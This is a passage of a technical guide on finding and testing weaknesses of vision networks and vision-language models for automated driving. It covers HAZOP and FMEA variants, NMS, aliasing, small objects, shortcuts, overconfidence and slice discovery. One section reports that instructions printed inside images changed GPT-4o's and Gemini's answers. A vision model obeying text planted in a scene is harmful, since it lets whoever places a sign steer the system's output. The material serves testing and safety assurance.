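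They also adapted the guide words. "Less" and "more" now refer to amounts of data, and there are five new words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" for deliberate attacks, and "incapable" for data that nobody can label. "Incapable" is particularly useful for vision. If annotators can't tell whether a distant shape is a person, the team has to decide what the network should learn from it and which answer counts as correct in the test.

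HILLS is weakest at analysing the inside of the network. Each layer is a node in a network of up to five layers, while the analysts group the layers of a larger network into functional blocks. Some of the resulting entries are specific, such as the possible loss of information from badly chosen pooling, which merges neighbouring values to make the image smaller. Others list only wrong outputs caused by too few layers, with more layers as the recommended fix. As with the vague entries in CV-HAZOP, a tester cannot tell from these what to photograph.

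A team may also stop before the lowest level. Qi and colleagues assume that remedies at the higher levels are easier, so the analysis can end once the team has found and dealt with every hazard there. This saves work, but it can leave gaps in a list meant for testing. For example, if the robot has acoustic guidance as a backup, the team may never record what the robot's camera network fails to recognise.

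The analysts connect the levels by looking for matching guide words. For example, they may link "no action" at the system level to "no localisation" lower down. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that this works only in the ideal case where everyone chooses the same words, and that the choice is quite subjective. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that assigns probabilities to causes and effects, but its numbers are only illustrative. They don't report testing whether the trained detector had the weaknesses they listed.

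A team using HILLS could have found the Tempe rule if it had made the tracker a node. None of the eleven nodes in the underwater example covers what the software stores from one frame to the next, so a team that copied them for a car would have missed the rule.

### Failure modes of a classifier

A newly trained network has no record of past failures for an FMEA to draw on, but its possible wrong answers are easy to list. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, reports that Salay and colleagues applied FMEA to a classification model in 2019, with automated driving as their case study.

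The number of entries in a simple version follows from the number of classes. If a detector has K classes, there are K(K − 1) ways to give an object the wrong label. It can also miss an object of any class, or report one that isn't there, which adds 2K more:

K(K − 1) + 2K = K(K + 1)

Uber's four classes give 20 failure modes, and a detector with ten classes has 110. For each failure mode, the analyst then fills in the usual FMEA columns, such as effect and severity.

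An analyst at Uber filling in the effect of "pedestrian labelled as other" would have had to find out what the rest of the software did with objects in that class. It treated them as stationary, so FMEA would probably have exposed one of the two rules that mattered in Tempe.

An analysis based on a table of single errors could easily have missed the rule about tracking history, because such a table doesn't show what happens when one label replaces another. Czarnecki and Kuwajima address this by describing errors as sequences and sorting them into patterns. Their analysis starts from dangerous behaviour of the vehicle and works backwards to the sequences of errors in a module that could produce it. For Tempe, the analyst would start with "the car does not slow down for a person crossing" and look for sequences of labels that could lead to it, such as rapid alternation between two classes.

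It is also difficult to rate how serious a wrong label is, because that depends on the vehicle's speed, its other sensors and the planning software. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) covers how to connect safety requirements for the whole vehicle to the performance of its perception component. Without that connection, the ratings in the severity column are little more than guesses.

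An FMEA of the outputs also doesn't explain why a network confuses two classes. To find the cause, the team has to look at how developers trained the network. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) identifies the factors that affect perceptual uncertainty when a network learns from labelled examples. A team could use such factors as prompts when filling in the FMEA's column of causes.

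### Catalogues of known network problems

A team can also start from the known weaknesses of neural networks. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), by Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, all at the car supplier Bosch, lists nine concerns about networks used for perception in driving.

Four of the nine weaknesses have to do with data. The training data may not represent the real world well, the world may change after training, the test images may be too similar to the training images, and the labels may be poor. Three are about the network's behaviour. Nobody knows what it does in rare critical situations, its confidence values are unreliable, and small disturbances can change its answer. The last two make safety hard to judge, because people can't follow how the network reaches its output and the usual scores don't reflect danger.

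Their example for the scores is an emergency braking system in a car travelling at 30 km/h. Failing to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away almost certainly makes no difference, but the usual scores count it the same as failing to detect one directly in front of the car, which makes the system look less safe than it is.

Willers and colleagues add the concerns to the chain in ISO 21448 as possible causes of functional insufficiencies. A team using the catalogue would write down the chain for its own network, ending with an error specific enough to test. For example, all the training images may come from one camera height (the concern), so the network recognises pedestrians poorly from a taller vehicle (the insufficiency) and misses a child close to the bumper of a van (the error).

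The catalogue is quick to use and includes problems a team might otherwise forget, such as overlap between training and test data. But it covers only the network. A team that checked Uber's system against it would have had good reason to worry about rare situations but no reason to examine the tracker.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) also rate the risks. They begin with five limitations from an earlier classification: networks may cope badly with unfamiliar situations, need too much computing power, be impossible to explain, give physically implausible answers, or react strongly to small disturbances. They then apply two standard procedures to each limitation.

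The hazard analysis from ISO 26262 rates how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and whether a driver could still prevent an accident. The risk assessment from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 rates the impact of an attack and how feasible it is. A network that needs too much computing time may recognise an obstacle too late for the car to brake. An attacker could cause the same delay with flickering lights, and Pavlitska and colleagues rate that risk as medium. They rate the risk as high for all three of their attack scenarios that exploit small disturbances or manipulated data.

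They also separate causes in a network's "nature", such as its architecture, from causes in its "nurture", such as biased data or poor labels. It is useful to record which kind of cause lies behind each weakness on a list, because more or better data can often fix problems of nurture but is much less likely to fix problems of nature.

The assessment can't reveal limitations beyond the five it starts from. Pavlitska and colleagues also acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on accident data or the views of a wider group of experts. One of the resulting safety goals is to detect objects reliably in diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios, which is far too broad to test. The ratings are more useful for deciding what to examine first.

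The limitation on implausible answers comes closest to describing the Tempe crash. It is implausible for an object to change from a vehicle to a bicycle within two seconds, and comparing the classifications over time might have detected the change. But Pavlitska and colleagues list the opposite hazard under this heading, in which the car reacts to obstacles that don't exist.

### Can anyone analyse a network by reading its design?

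HAZOP and FMEA rely on knowing what each part of a system is for, but no one can say what a particular weight in a neural network is for. Willers and colleagues argue that this makes a network's weaknesses difficult and sometimes impossible to identify, and that it hinders common methods such as fault tree analysis. People also describe a difficult scene in terms of weather, objects and light, while the network processes pixel values, so a scene that is hard for the network may look ordinary to an analyst.

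This is a good argument against applying guide words to individual weights, and the thin entries in HILLS for the inside of the network support it. But a working perception system also contains many things that people chose and wrote down, which analysts can examine.

A camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shows a 1.7-metre-tall pedestrian 100 metres away as 1,000 × 1.7 / 100 = 17 pixels high. If the network makes its predictions on a grid 32 times coarser than the image, that pedestrian is about half a cell high. An analyst can tell from the focal length and the network's architecture alone that distant pedestrians need a test.

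A dataset's labelling instructions show whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, a cyclist or both. Its recording logs show which cities, seasons and camera positions are missing.

**Loss.** Classifiers commonly learn by minimising

L = −Σ ln p(correct class)

where the sum runs over all training examples and p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Take 1,000 examples, of which two show people pushing bicycles. If the probability for those two falls from 0.9 to 0.1, L rises by 2 × ln 9, or about 4.4. If it rises from 0.95 to 0.955 for the other 998, L falls by about 5.2. Training therefore favours the change, even though the network now gets both rare cases wrong. The formula doesn't prove that this will happen, but it shows that nothing in the loss prevents it.

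Many detectors propose several boxes for the same object and then, in post-processing, delete any box that overlaps too much with a more confident one. Suppose the limit is an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5, and two people of equal size stand side by side, partly overlapping in the picture. If their boxes have width w and their centres are a distance s apart, the IoU is (w − s)/(w + s), which exceeds 0.5 when s is less than w/3. With boxes 60 pixels wide, the software deletes one person's box if the centres are less than 20 pixels apart, even if the network found both people.

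**State** is everything the software remembers from earlier frames, including when it resets that memory. Uber's reset rule, for example, was explicit in the design, so anyone analysing the tracker could have read it without understanding any weights.

Design analysis still can't show what the network has actually learned. If the network recognises pedestrians partly by the pavement behind them, the team will find out only by running the model. The analysis also produces suspected weaknesses, some of which won't exist in the trained system. This is acceptable for a test list, since an unnecessary test does far less harm than a missing one.

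How much of an algorithm analysts can read depends on how developers build the system. Pavlitska and colleagues assume separate modules for sensing, perception, planning and control, and Uber's software had a distinct step that predicted paths. A single network that learns to steer directly from camera images may still lose track of a pedestrian's movement when its interpretation of the pedestrian changes, but analysts will not find a written rule that causes this.

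## Internal weaknesses of vision networks and the tests that expose them

Some weaknesses occur in so many vision networks that a team can list them before studying its own system. To test for one of them, the team needs a picture that a person can read easily, because in a foggy picture nobody could tell whether the fog or the network caused the failure. A second picture that differs in only one respect also helps. If the system succeeds on one and fails on the other, that difference is the likely cause.

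Much of the best-known evidence dates from before 2025. Newer designs have removed some of these weaknesses but not others, so a team has to check which ones apply to the architecture it uses.

### Deleting one of two people

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes a box that overlaps too much with a more confident one. If the boxes around two people are equally tall, 40 pixels wide and offset sideways by 10 pixels, they share a strip 30 pixels wide and together cover 50, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. With an IoU limit of 0.5, NMS deletes one of the two people. Raising the limit to 0.7 keeps both, because NMS then deletes a 40-pixel box only at offsets below 7.1 pixels, but it also leaves more duplicates.

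Huang, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *NMS by Representative Region*, calculated how many people NMS removes in CrowdHuman, a dataset of crowded scenes. They assumed a perfect detector that draws an exact box around each of the 99,481 people in the validation images. After NMS with a limit of 0.5, only 90,232 boxes remained, so NMS alone lost 9.3% of the people. At 0.7 it lost about 1%, but a real detector then produced many more false positives. *Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2020) reports the same trade-off when the limit rises only from 0.5 to 0.6.

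Real detectors do worse in crowds than this calculation suggests. *ODAM* (2023) gives separate results for the 21,208 people in CrowdHuman whose box overlaps a neighbour's by more than 0.5 and for everyone else. Faster R-CNN, an older detector, found 64.2% of the overlapping people and 83.6% of the rest. NMS explains only part of the gap, since people in a crowd also hide one another. A refined version of NMS raised the share of overlapping people found from 64.2% to 68.2%. With another detector, FCOS, the share rose from 61.6% to 75.1%, although the two versions of NMS also used different confidence thresholds.

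The way annotators draw boxes also affects how much they overlap. CrowdHuman's full-body boxes overlap more because they include the hidden parts of each person. In one example from Huang and colleagues, two people have an IoU of 0.63 between their full boxes but 0.18 between their visible parts. When the group used the visible parts for NMS, the share of people found rose from 88.6% to 93.3%.

DETR-family detectors don't use NMS. During training, the software matches each real object to exactly one prediction and counts the others as wrong, so the network learns to make a single confident prediction per object. This avoids the limit that NMS puts on how many objects a detector can find. In *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* (2020), applying NMS to the CrowdHuman annotations kept 95% of the people, while two detectors retrained to work without NMS found 98.1% and 97.6%. But a detector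 without NMS can still do poorly in crowds. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020), the original DETR found only 82.7% of the people, fewer than older detectors that used NMS.

Adding NMS to recent members of the family barely changes their results. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Order Matters*, added it to two of them on CrowdHuman. Average precision (AP), a score out of 100 that combines missed objects and false detections, changed by between −0.3 and +0.2 points, depending on the limit. When they cut the detectors' decoder from the usual six stages to one, the duplicates came back, and adding NMS improved AP by 2.4 to 3 points. A developer who shortens such a network to save computing time may therefore have to add NMS again, which would bring back the weakness.

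The YOLO detectors, which developers often use in real-time systems, now offer outputs with and without NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) describes a default output that works without NMS and reports at most 300 objects per image, and a second output that uses NMS and is typically slightly more accurate. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025) describes a similar choice for the small models of the later YOLO27, whose medium and large models work without NMS. It also warns that leaving out NMS does not resolve severe occlusion. A tester therefore can't tell from the model's name alone whether the weakness applies, and has to ask which output the product uses.

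The test is a series of photographs of two people at nearly the same distance from the camera, in which one moves sideways behind the other in small steps. The tester should save the boxes from before and after NMS. If both people have a box before NMS and only one has a box afterwards, NMS is the cause. If only one had a box before NMS, the network failed to separate the two people. The remedy depends on the product. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that several boxes on one pedestrian are less of a problem for an automated vehicle than false detections scattered around the scene. A car maker that agrees can set a higher overlap limit than a company that counts visitors.

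### Changing the answer by moving the image one pixel

Networks shrink an image in stages, often by keeping only every second value. Take a pattern of fine stripes in which bright pixels (1) and dark pixels (0) alternate:

1 0 1 0 1 0 → keep every second value → 1 1 1

If the camera turns slightly and the pattern moves by one pixel, the result is the opposite:

0 1 0 1 0 1 → keep every second value → 0 0 0

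The stripes become a plain bright surface in one case and a plain dark one in the other. Engineers call this error aliasing, and it occurs whenever the samples are too far apart for the detail in the picture. The usual fix is to blur the image before sampling. Averaging each pixel with its neighbour gives 0.5 at every pixel, regardless of where the stripes lie, so the output is stable but no longer contains the stripes.

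*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) showed that a shift of one pixel can completely change a network's prediction. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested whether much larger training sets solve this problem, as many researchers had hoped. They used open-CLIP and DINOv2, both trained on very large image collections. They cropped a 224-by-224-pixel window from a slightly larger picture and moved the window by one pixel, which has much the same effect as turning the camera slightly. At least one such shift changed the class label in about 7% of the images for DINOv2 and about 15% for open-CLIP.

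The networks' internal description of the image, a list of numbers that other programs can use as input, was less stable than their labels. Shifman and Weiss searched 1,300 pictures of the same class for the one with the most similar description. After a one-pixel shift, the search returned a different picture for about 40% of the images. This test is strict because many of the 1,300 pictures resemble each other. Still, stable labels don't guarantee a stable description, which matters to a team that builds its own detector on such a network.

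Vision transformers, now a common architecture, divide the image into square patches at fixed positions. Shifting the image moves parts of an object from one patch to the next, and many of these networks also add a code for each patch's position. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) rebuilt a transformer called XCiT so that every step either tolerates shifts or filters the signal before sampling it. They compared it with the standard version on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

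| Model | Accuracy | Same answer after a random shift | Accuracy at the worst shift of up to 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano, standard | 70.4% | 83.7% | 50.9% |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 69.9% |
| XCiT-Small, standard | 82.0% | 91.4% | 70.9% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 81.3% |

Removing aliasing barely reduces accuracy but takes much more computing. Training the alias-free small model took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the standard one. The shifts in the table are cyclic, meaning that pixels pushed out on one side come back in on the other, which doesn't happen with a real camera. With realistic shifts, the alias-free model still did better than the other transformers in the comparison. A method that needs less computing gave the same answer after every whole-pixel shift but only 94% of the time after half-pixel shifts, so tests should include shifts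 by fractions of a pixel.

The same sensitivity appears in vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted images sideways by up to 16 pixels. At least one of the shifts changed the answer for 19% of images with GPT-4o and for 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, report a corresponding figure of 16.8% for Qwen3-VL-2B, a newer but small model. Any single shift changed only 6% to 8% of answers for each of the three models.

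An average score shows very little of this. In the experiment by Wani and colleagues, shifts made 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right, so most of the changes cancelled out. Testers have to compare the answers image by image to find them.

To test for this weakness, testers can crop windows at neighbouring positions from one large photograph, keeping the object fully visible in each. Fine repeated patterns, such as a distant fence or a striped shirt, are the most likely to cause errors. For a driving system, a short video from a slowly turning camera is also useful. A label that changes from frame to frame can do more damage than a single wrong one if the tracker, like Uber's in Tempe, discards an object's history whenever its class changes.

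### Losing people who are far away

In the earlier example, a pedestrian 100 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels was 17 pixels tall in the image. That is about the height of one patch in a vision transformer with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If the pedestrian is 5 pixels wide, they cover about 85 pixels, while a patch contains 256, so most of the network's input from that part of the image is background.

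Many systems also shrink the camera image before the network processes it. The table shows what remains when an image 1,920 pixels wide is reduced to 640.

| Distance | Adult (1.7 m), full image | Adult, reduced image | Child (1 m), full image | Child, reduced image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 68 pixels | 23 pixels | 40 pixels | 13 pixels |
| 50 m | 34 pixels | 11 pixels | 20 pixels | 7 pixels |
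| 100 m | 17 pixels | 6 pixels | 10 pixels | 3 pixels |

*Pixel-Level Transformers in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes dividing an image into patches as compression that can permanently lose information. It cites experiments by Wang and colleagues in which smaller patches generally led to lower test error. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) studied medical images. In one experiment, accuracy averaged over the classes rose from 49.5% with patches 64 pixels wide to 81.0% with single-pixel patches. The best patch size varied between one and four pixels, depending on the architecture.

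The computation required keeps developers from using small patches everywhere. An image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 8,100 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Halving the patch width quadruples the number of patches, so a standard transformer, which compares every patch with every other, makes 16 times as many comparisons.

Better detectors have not closed the accuracy gap between small and large objects. In tests by Wu and colleagues on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, Def-DETR++ had an average precision (AP) of 30.0 for small objects (less than 32 by 32 pixels in area) and 61.5 for large ones. A much stronger detector in the same paper had 42.5 and 74.9, which is still a gap of more than 30 points.

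Input size also affects detection in practice. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) tested a YOLOv8 detector on two street scenes filmed from above. With images 1,280 pixels wide, the detector found 43% of the pedestrians in one scene and 26% in the other. In a small trial at the default width of 640 pixels, it made at most five detections in four frames of each scene. The camera angle probably also contributed to the missed detections, because people look different from above. In a third scene, filmed from almost straight overhead, the detector found only 9% of the pedestrians even at 1,280 pixels.

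The distance at which a vehicle must detect pedestrians depends on how quickly it can stop. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a dataset of thermal images for driving, interprets an American requirement for emergency braking to mean that a car travelling at 100 km/h must detect pedestrians at least 50 metres away. At that distance, a child one metre tall is 16.5 pixels high for one of the dataset's two cameras and 23.3 for the other. More than 35% of the people labelled in two such datasets are 29 pixels tall or less. The standard benchmark for pedestrian detectors can conceal failures to detect such small figures, since *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* notes that its most common subset selects people by their visibility and their height in pixels.

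For the test, one adult and one child can walk away from the camera in clear weather while the tester takes a picture every ten metres until they are past the braking distance. The images must then go through the product's own preprocessing. If a team tests the network on full-size images but the product shrinks them, the network will perform much better in the test than it does for customers.

### Recognising cows by the grass

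If 950 of 1,000 cow pictures show the cow on grass, a model that labels any picture that contains grass as "cow" finds 95% of the cows and misses the other 50. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut.

Ordinary training does not prevent shortcuts. Willers and colleagues point out that present networks learn correlations in their data, not the meaning or causes of what the images show. If grass and horns both predict the label, nothing in training favours the horns. In Pavlitska and colleagues' terms, this is a problem of nurture, so adding pictures of cows on beaches and in barns to the training data should help. But developers usually take their test pictures from the same source as the training pictures, so 95% of the cows in the test pictures also stand on grass.

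A real network is more likely to combine both cues, which makes the fault harder to notice. If it recognises 99% of the cows on grass and 60% of the others, its overall score is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60%, or about 97%.

Pictures of cows alone show only half of the problem, because the shortcut also reports a cow in an empty meadow. Testers need all four combinations:

| | Grass | No grass |
|---|---|---|
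| Cow | Shortcut gives the right answer | Shortcut misses the cow |
| No cow | Shortcut reports a cow | Shortcut gives the right answer |

With equal numbers of pictures in the four cells, the pure shortcut scores 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

Tests by Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that current models depend on a regularity of this kind. Rotating images by 30 degrees to either side changed at least one answer for 14% to 30% of the images across five freely available vision-language models. Four of the five were more sensitive to rotation than to any other change the group tried. The group suspects that the models learned mostly from upright pictures. The evidence is indirect, because rotation can change the correct answer to some questions, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up.

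For driving, the equivalents of the cow on the beach are a pedestrian on a motorway with no pavement in sight, a person lying down, and a child in a costume. The equivalent of the empty meadow is an empty zebra crossing. The team can find more candidates by checking what else is visible in nearly all the training pictures of a class. This works only for shortcuts that someone suspects, but automated searches can look for the rest.

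### Giving an unknown object a known name

A classifier calculates a score z for each class it knows. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(class i) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

The sum runs over all the known classes, so the probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a network trained to recognize only cars, pedestrians and cyclists is shown a mattress lying on the road. If its scores for those classes are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the network classifies the mattress as a car.

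Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −8, −9 and −10, which might mean that the mattress resembles none of the three classes, also give 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying the scores in the first case by five, to 10, 5 and 0, raises the probability of "car" to 99.3%, although the order of the classes doesn't change.

An unknown object may not get a low probability. According to Willers and colleagues, networks with softmax tend to be overconfident even on inputs close to their training data. If they use the common ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, they can become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from that data. This happens because such a network consists of linear pieces. Far enough out in any direction, only one piece applies, so the scores and the differences between them can keep growing, as they did from 2, 1, 0 to 10, 5, 0. Pixel values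 have an upper limit, so no real photograph is infinitely far from the training data, but the argument still shows that nothing in the design makes the network less certain when an object is unfamiliar.

Many detectors avoid softmax over the known objects by calculating a separate probability for each class:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

For scores of −8, −9 and −10, all three probabilities are below 0.04%. The detector then reports nothing, which is correct if the road is empty but dangerous if there is a mattress on it. Adding a class for all other objects helps only if the rest of the software treats the objects in it as obstacles. Uber's software had such a class but assumed that everything in it was stationary.

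Vision-language models can in principle name anything, but many benchmarks restrict them to a small, closed set of answers. Wani and colleagues, for instance, calculate the probability the model assigns to each option and count the most probable one as its answer, even if all the options are unlikely. This makes stability easier to measure, but it can't show whether the model would have answered that none of the options fits.

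The test pictures should show clearly visible objects outside the label set, such as a mattress, a horse-drawn carriage or an overturned trailer. Each has a matching picture with a known object in the same place. For both pictures, testers record the name the system gives the object and its confidence. They should also record whether the system reports any obstacle at all, because detecting an obstacle matters more for braking than naming it correctly.

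### Answering without looking closely

A vision-language model has two main parts. An image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model uses these numbers and the question to write an answer. Either part can cause a mistake even when the picture is clear.

Developers often train the encoder to match pictures with their captions. Two photographs of a parked car, one with its door open and one with it closed, might both have the caption "a red car in a street". Training then does little to make the encoder distinguish them, and if their codes are nearly the same, the language model has almost no information about whether the door is open.

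Engineers measure the similarity of two codes by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for codes that point in the same direction. For two codes of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99, the distance between them is

√(2 − 2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.14

In the experiment by Wani and colleagues, shifting or cropping a picture slightly left a cosine of about 0.99 between its original and new codes in the last layer of the language model. If opening the car door changes the code by the same amount, it has no more effect than moving the camera slightly. A change this small can still be enough for the model to tell two pictures apart if it is in a direction the model has learned to use. Testers should therefore use a high cosine to pick pairs of pictures to try, and use the model's answers to judge whether it fails on them.

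The language model can also answer from associations in its training text without using the picture. Texts about junctions often mention traffic lights, so a model may answer "yes" to a question about a traffic light whatever the picture shows. NaturalBench, one of the datasets that Rosenfeld and colleagues used, counters this by pairing each question with two images that have different answers. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly from the pictures and the rest from text associations. Those associations give the same answer for both images in a pair, which is right for exactly one of them. The model therefore gets 60% + 40%/2 = 80% of the images right, but it gets both images right for only 60% of the questions. The second score is a better measure of how often the model uses the pictures.

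Wani and colleagues describe a more direct check, in which the tester asks the question with a blank image and records the probability of "yes". If the probability is about the same with the real image, the image had little influence on the answer. They also found that damaging the images can reduce false "yes" answers on a test of whether models invent objects, because the models become more cautious. Since this can improve the score, testers should also count the real objects that the model no longer reports.

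Words inside the picture can influence the answer too. Rosenfeld and colleagues printed instructions such as "Answer 'No'" in red near the middle of the images. At least one of these texts changed GPT-4o's answer for 92% of the images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 41%. Wani and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the words or the covered pixels caused such changes by comparing three overlays of the same shape on Qwen3-VL-2B. Text that named an answer changed 19.2% of the answers, random characters 6.4% and empty boxes 4.3%, so the meaning mattered most. Outside the laboratory, the text could be on an advertisement, a shirt or a deliberately placed sign.

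GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old, and their figures don't describe the best models of late 2026, but there are still reasons to keep testing. Within the model families that Wani and colleagues examined, larger models were more accurate but no more stable. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (September 2026) shows that a slight change in exposure can still alter the answers of recent models. In its example, the model's two answers begin with the same words but end by predicting different actions.

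A benchmark can test the encoder by asking the same question about two photographs that differ in one detail relevant to the task, such as whether a car door is open or closed. Asking each question again with a blank image tests whether the model is answering from language habits. A third version of the photograph, with misleading words on a sign in the scene, tests whether the model follows irrelevant text.

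### From weakness to test case

| Weakness | Test images | Sign of the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NMS deletes overlapping boxes | Two people side by side, with one moving behind the other in small steps | Both have a box before NMS and only one has a box after it |
| Subsampling | Windows cut from one photograph at offsets of one pixel or less, with fine patterns in some | The answer changes although the object stays fully visible |
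| Low resolution | The same adult and child every ten metres, up to and beyond the braking distance | Detection stops at a distance where the car still needs it |
| Shortcuts | The object without its usual background, and the background without the object | The system misses the first or reports the object in the second |
| Closed label set | A clearly visible object from outside the label set, and a known object in the same place | The unknown object gets a confident known name, or no detection at all |
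| Similar codes for different images | Two photographs that differ in one relevant detail, with the same question | The model gives the same answer to both |
| Language habits | Two images with opposite answers to one question, and a blank image | The answer is the same for all three |
| Obedience to text in the image | The same scene with and without misleading words on a sign | The answer follows the words |

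## Finding unlisted weaknesses by probing the trained model

The tests described so far all start from a suspected weakness. To find weaknesses nobody suspected, a team runs the trained model on many images and looks for something the failures have in common. The images can come from an existing test set or an image generator. A program, a person or a language model can choose what to try next.

### Changing images by template

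*Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple way to start. A program divides each image into square patches and rotates, covers, blurs or shuffles some of them. The tester fills in the numbers in a template such as "after p% of the patches are rotated, the model should still give q% of the images their original label." With p = 30 and q = 95, a model fails if it keeps the label for only 900 of 1,000 images.

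A vision transformer withstood changes to image patches better than ResNet-50, an older convolutional network. Covering patches did more damage than rotating or blurring them. Changes to the centre of the image had a larger effect, as expected, since the object is usually there. Testers should set q according to what people still recognise, since nobody could name an object that is mostly covered.

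A template reveals only sensitivity to the changes its author thought of. For example, rotating patches would not show that a model mistakes flies on flowers for bees.

### Grouping the errors

**Slice discovery** searches for groups of similar images on which a model does badly, without anyone naming the groups beforehand. It uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network calculates for each image. Similar images usually have similar embeddings, so a program can treat the images as points in a space and look for regions where errors are concentrated.

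d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one such place at a time. Each image i has a position x_i and a loss ℓ_i, which measures how wrong the model was. A region with centre μ and precision τ gives the image a weight:

k_i = max(1 − τ|x_i − μ|², 0)

The program adjusts μ and τ to maximize the weighted average loss, Σk_iℓ_i / Σk_i, while keeping the total weight Σk_i above a minimum. Without the minimum, the region would shrink to the single image with the highest loss. For vision models, d'Eon and colleagues set the minimum at 2% of the dataset. After finding a region, the program reduces the losses there and searches again.

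They tried this on a network trained to predict gender from photographs of faces. The first five regions contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The images with the highest individual losses were a mix of blurred, badly lit and badly framed faces, which would have taught a tester much less.

A person still has to look at each region and work out what the images share. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, automated this step too. Their method has three stages:

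1. **Embed:** CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, gives every image a position. It can also give a phrase a position in the same space.
2. **Group:** a clustering program forms groups whose members are close together and also share the same true label and the same prediction. One setting determines how much the labels and predictions count compared with the positions.
3. **Name:** the program averages the positions of the images in a group and subtracts the average for their class. If the group consists of cars in snow, subtracting the average car should leave roughly "snow". The program then picks the closest of several thousand phrases.

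Later methods change individual stages. *DEXTER* (2025) starts from the model instead of the images. It searches for words that strongly activate a class, then uses CLIP to find images that match them. One test used a model that recognises blond hair, with blond men as the rare group. *DEXTER* did better than earlier methods on the worst slice in that test, and about as well as they did on Waterbirds, a dataset in which some birds appear against the wrong background.

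*CB-SLICE* (2026) works only with models that first predict named concepts, such as wing colour, and then derive the label from them. It forms groups from the model's errors alone. On Waterbirds, the share of correct images among the top ten in a group was up to about 65 percentage points higher than with the 2020 method GEORGE.

For driving, a more important change is to group objects instead of whole images. A detector may find nine pedestrians in a picture and miss the tenth, and an error score for the whole image doesn't show which one was missed. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, 2025) extends slice discovery to individual objects in detection and segmentation. It includes a new benchmark because existing ones mostly cover image classification.

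### How many planted weaknesses the methods recover

Nobody has a full list of a real model's weaknesses, so researchers plant some and count how many a method recovers. Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 test cases using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They planted these weaknesses by making a subgroup rare in the training data, linking a class to an irrelevant feature, or giving a subgroup many wrong labels. In some cases they simulated the model's predictions instead of training a model.

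Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. For photographs, it ranked the correct name first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice, and among the top ten in 49% to 57%.

For slices that came from an irrelevant feature, simply sorting the images by true label and predicted label beat Domino's clustering. A team that suspects shortcuts can do this in a few minutes, before installing anything more elaborate.

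In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) also wanted to count false findings. This is possible only if the model has no weaknesses other than the planted ones, so they used artificial images of coloured shapes and trained networks to detect whether a square was present. In each of 100 experiments, they deliberately mislabelled the training images in one to three subgroups, such as images with both a square and a circle. The networks learned to fail on these subgroups and were correct on about 99% of other images.

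A subgroup counted as recovered if the method's slices that lay at least 80% inside it together covered at least 80% of it. In a second set of experiments, with photographs from COCO, Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds to 50%. Their own method, PlaneSpot, reduces the embedding to two dimensions before clustering.

| Method | Recovered, artificial images | False findings, artificial images | Recovered, photographs |
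|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Even the best method missed about half of the planted weaknesses in photographs, despite the easier limits. All the methods did worse when a model had several weaknesses, often because they merged two into one slice. With photographs, they also found narrow weaknesses, such as "elephants with people", less often than broad ones, such as "zebras". This is unfortunate for hazard identification, because analysts are more likely to have thought of the broad ones already.

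The low rates of false findings probably understate the rates for real systems. The networks made almost no errors outside the planted subgroups, so a method had little to group by mistake. The calculation also left out experiments in which a method recovered nothing. Plumb and colleagues couldn't calculate a rate for photographs, because a network trained on them also has weaknesses that nobody planted.

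Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give users a false sense of security. At these recovery rates, a search that finds no weaknesses is little evidence that the model has none.

### Whether people draw the right conclusions

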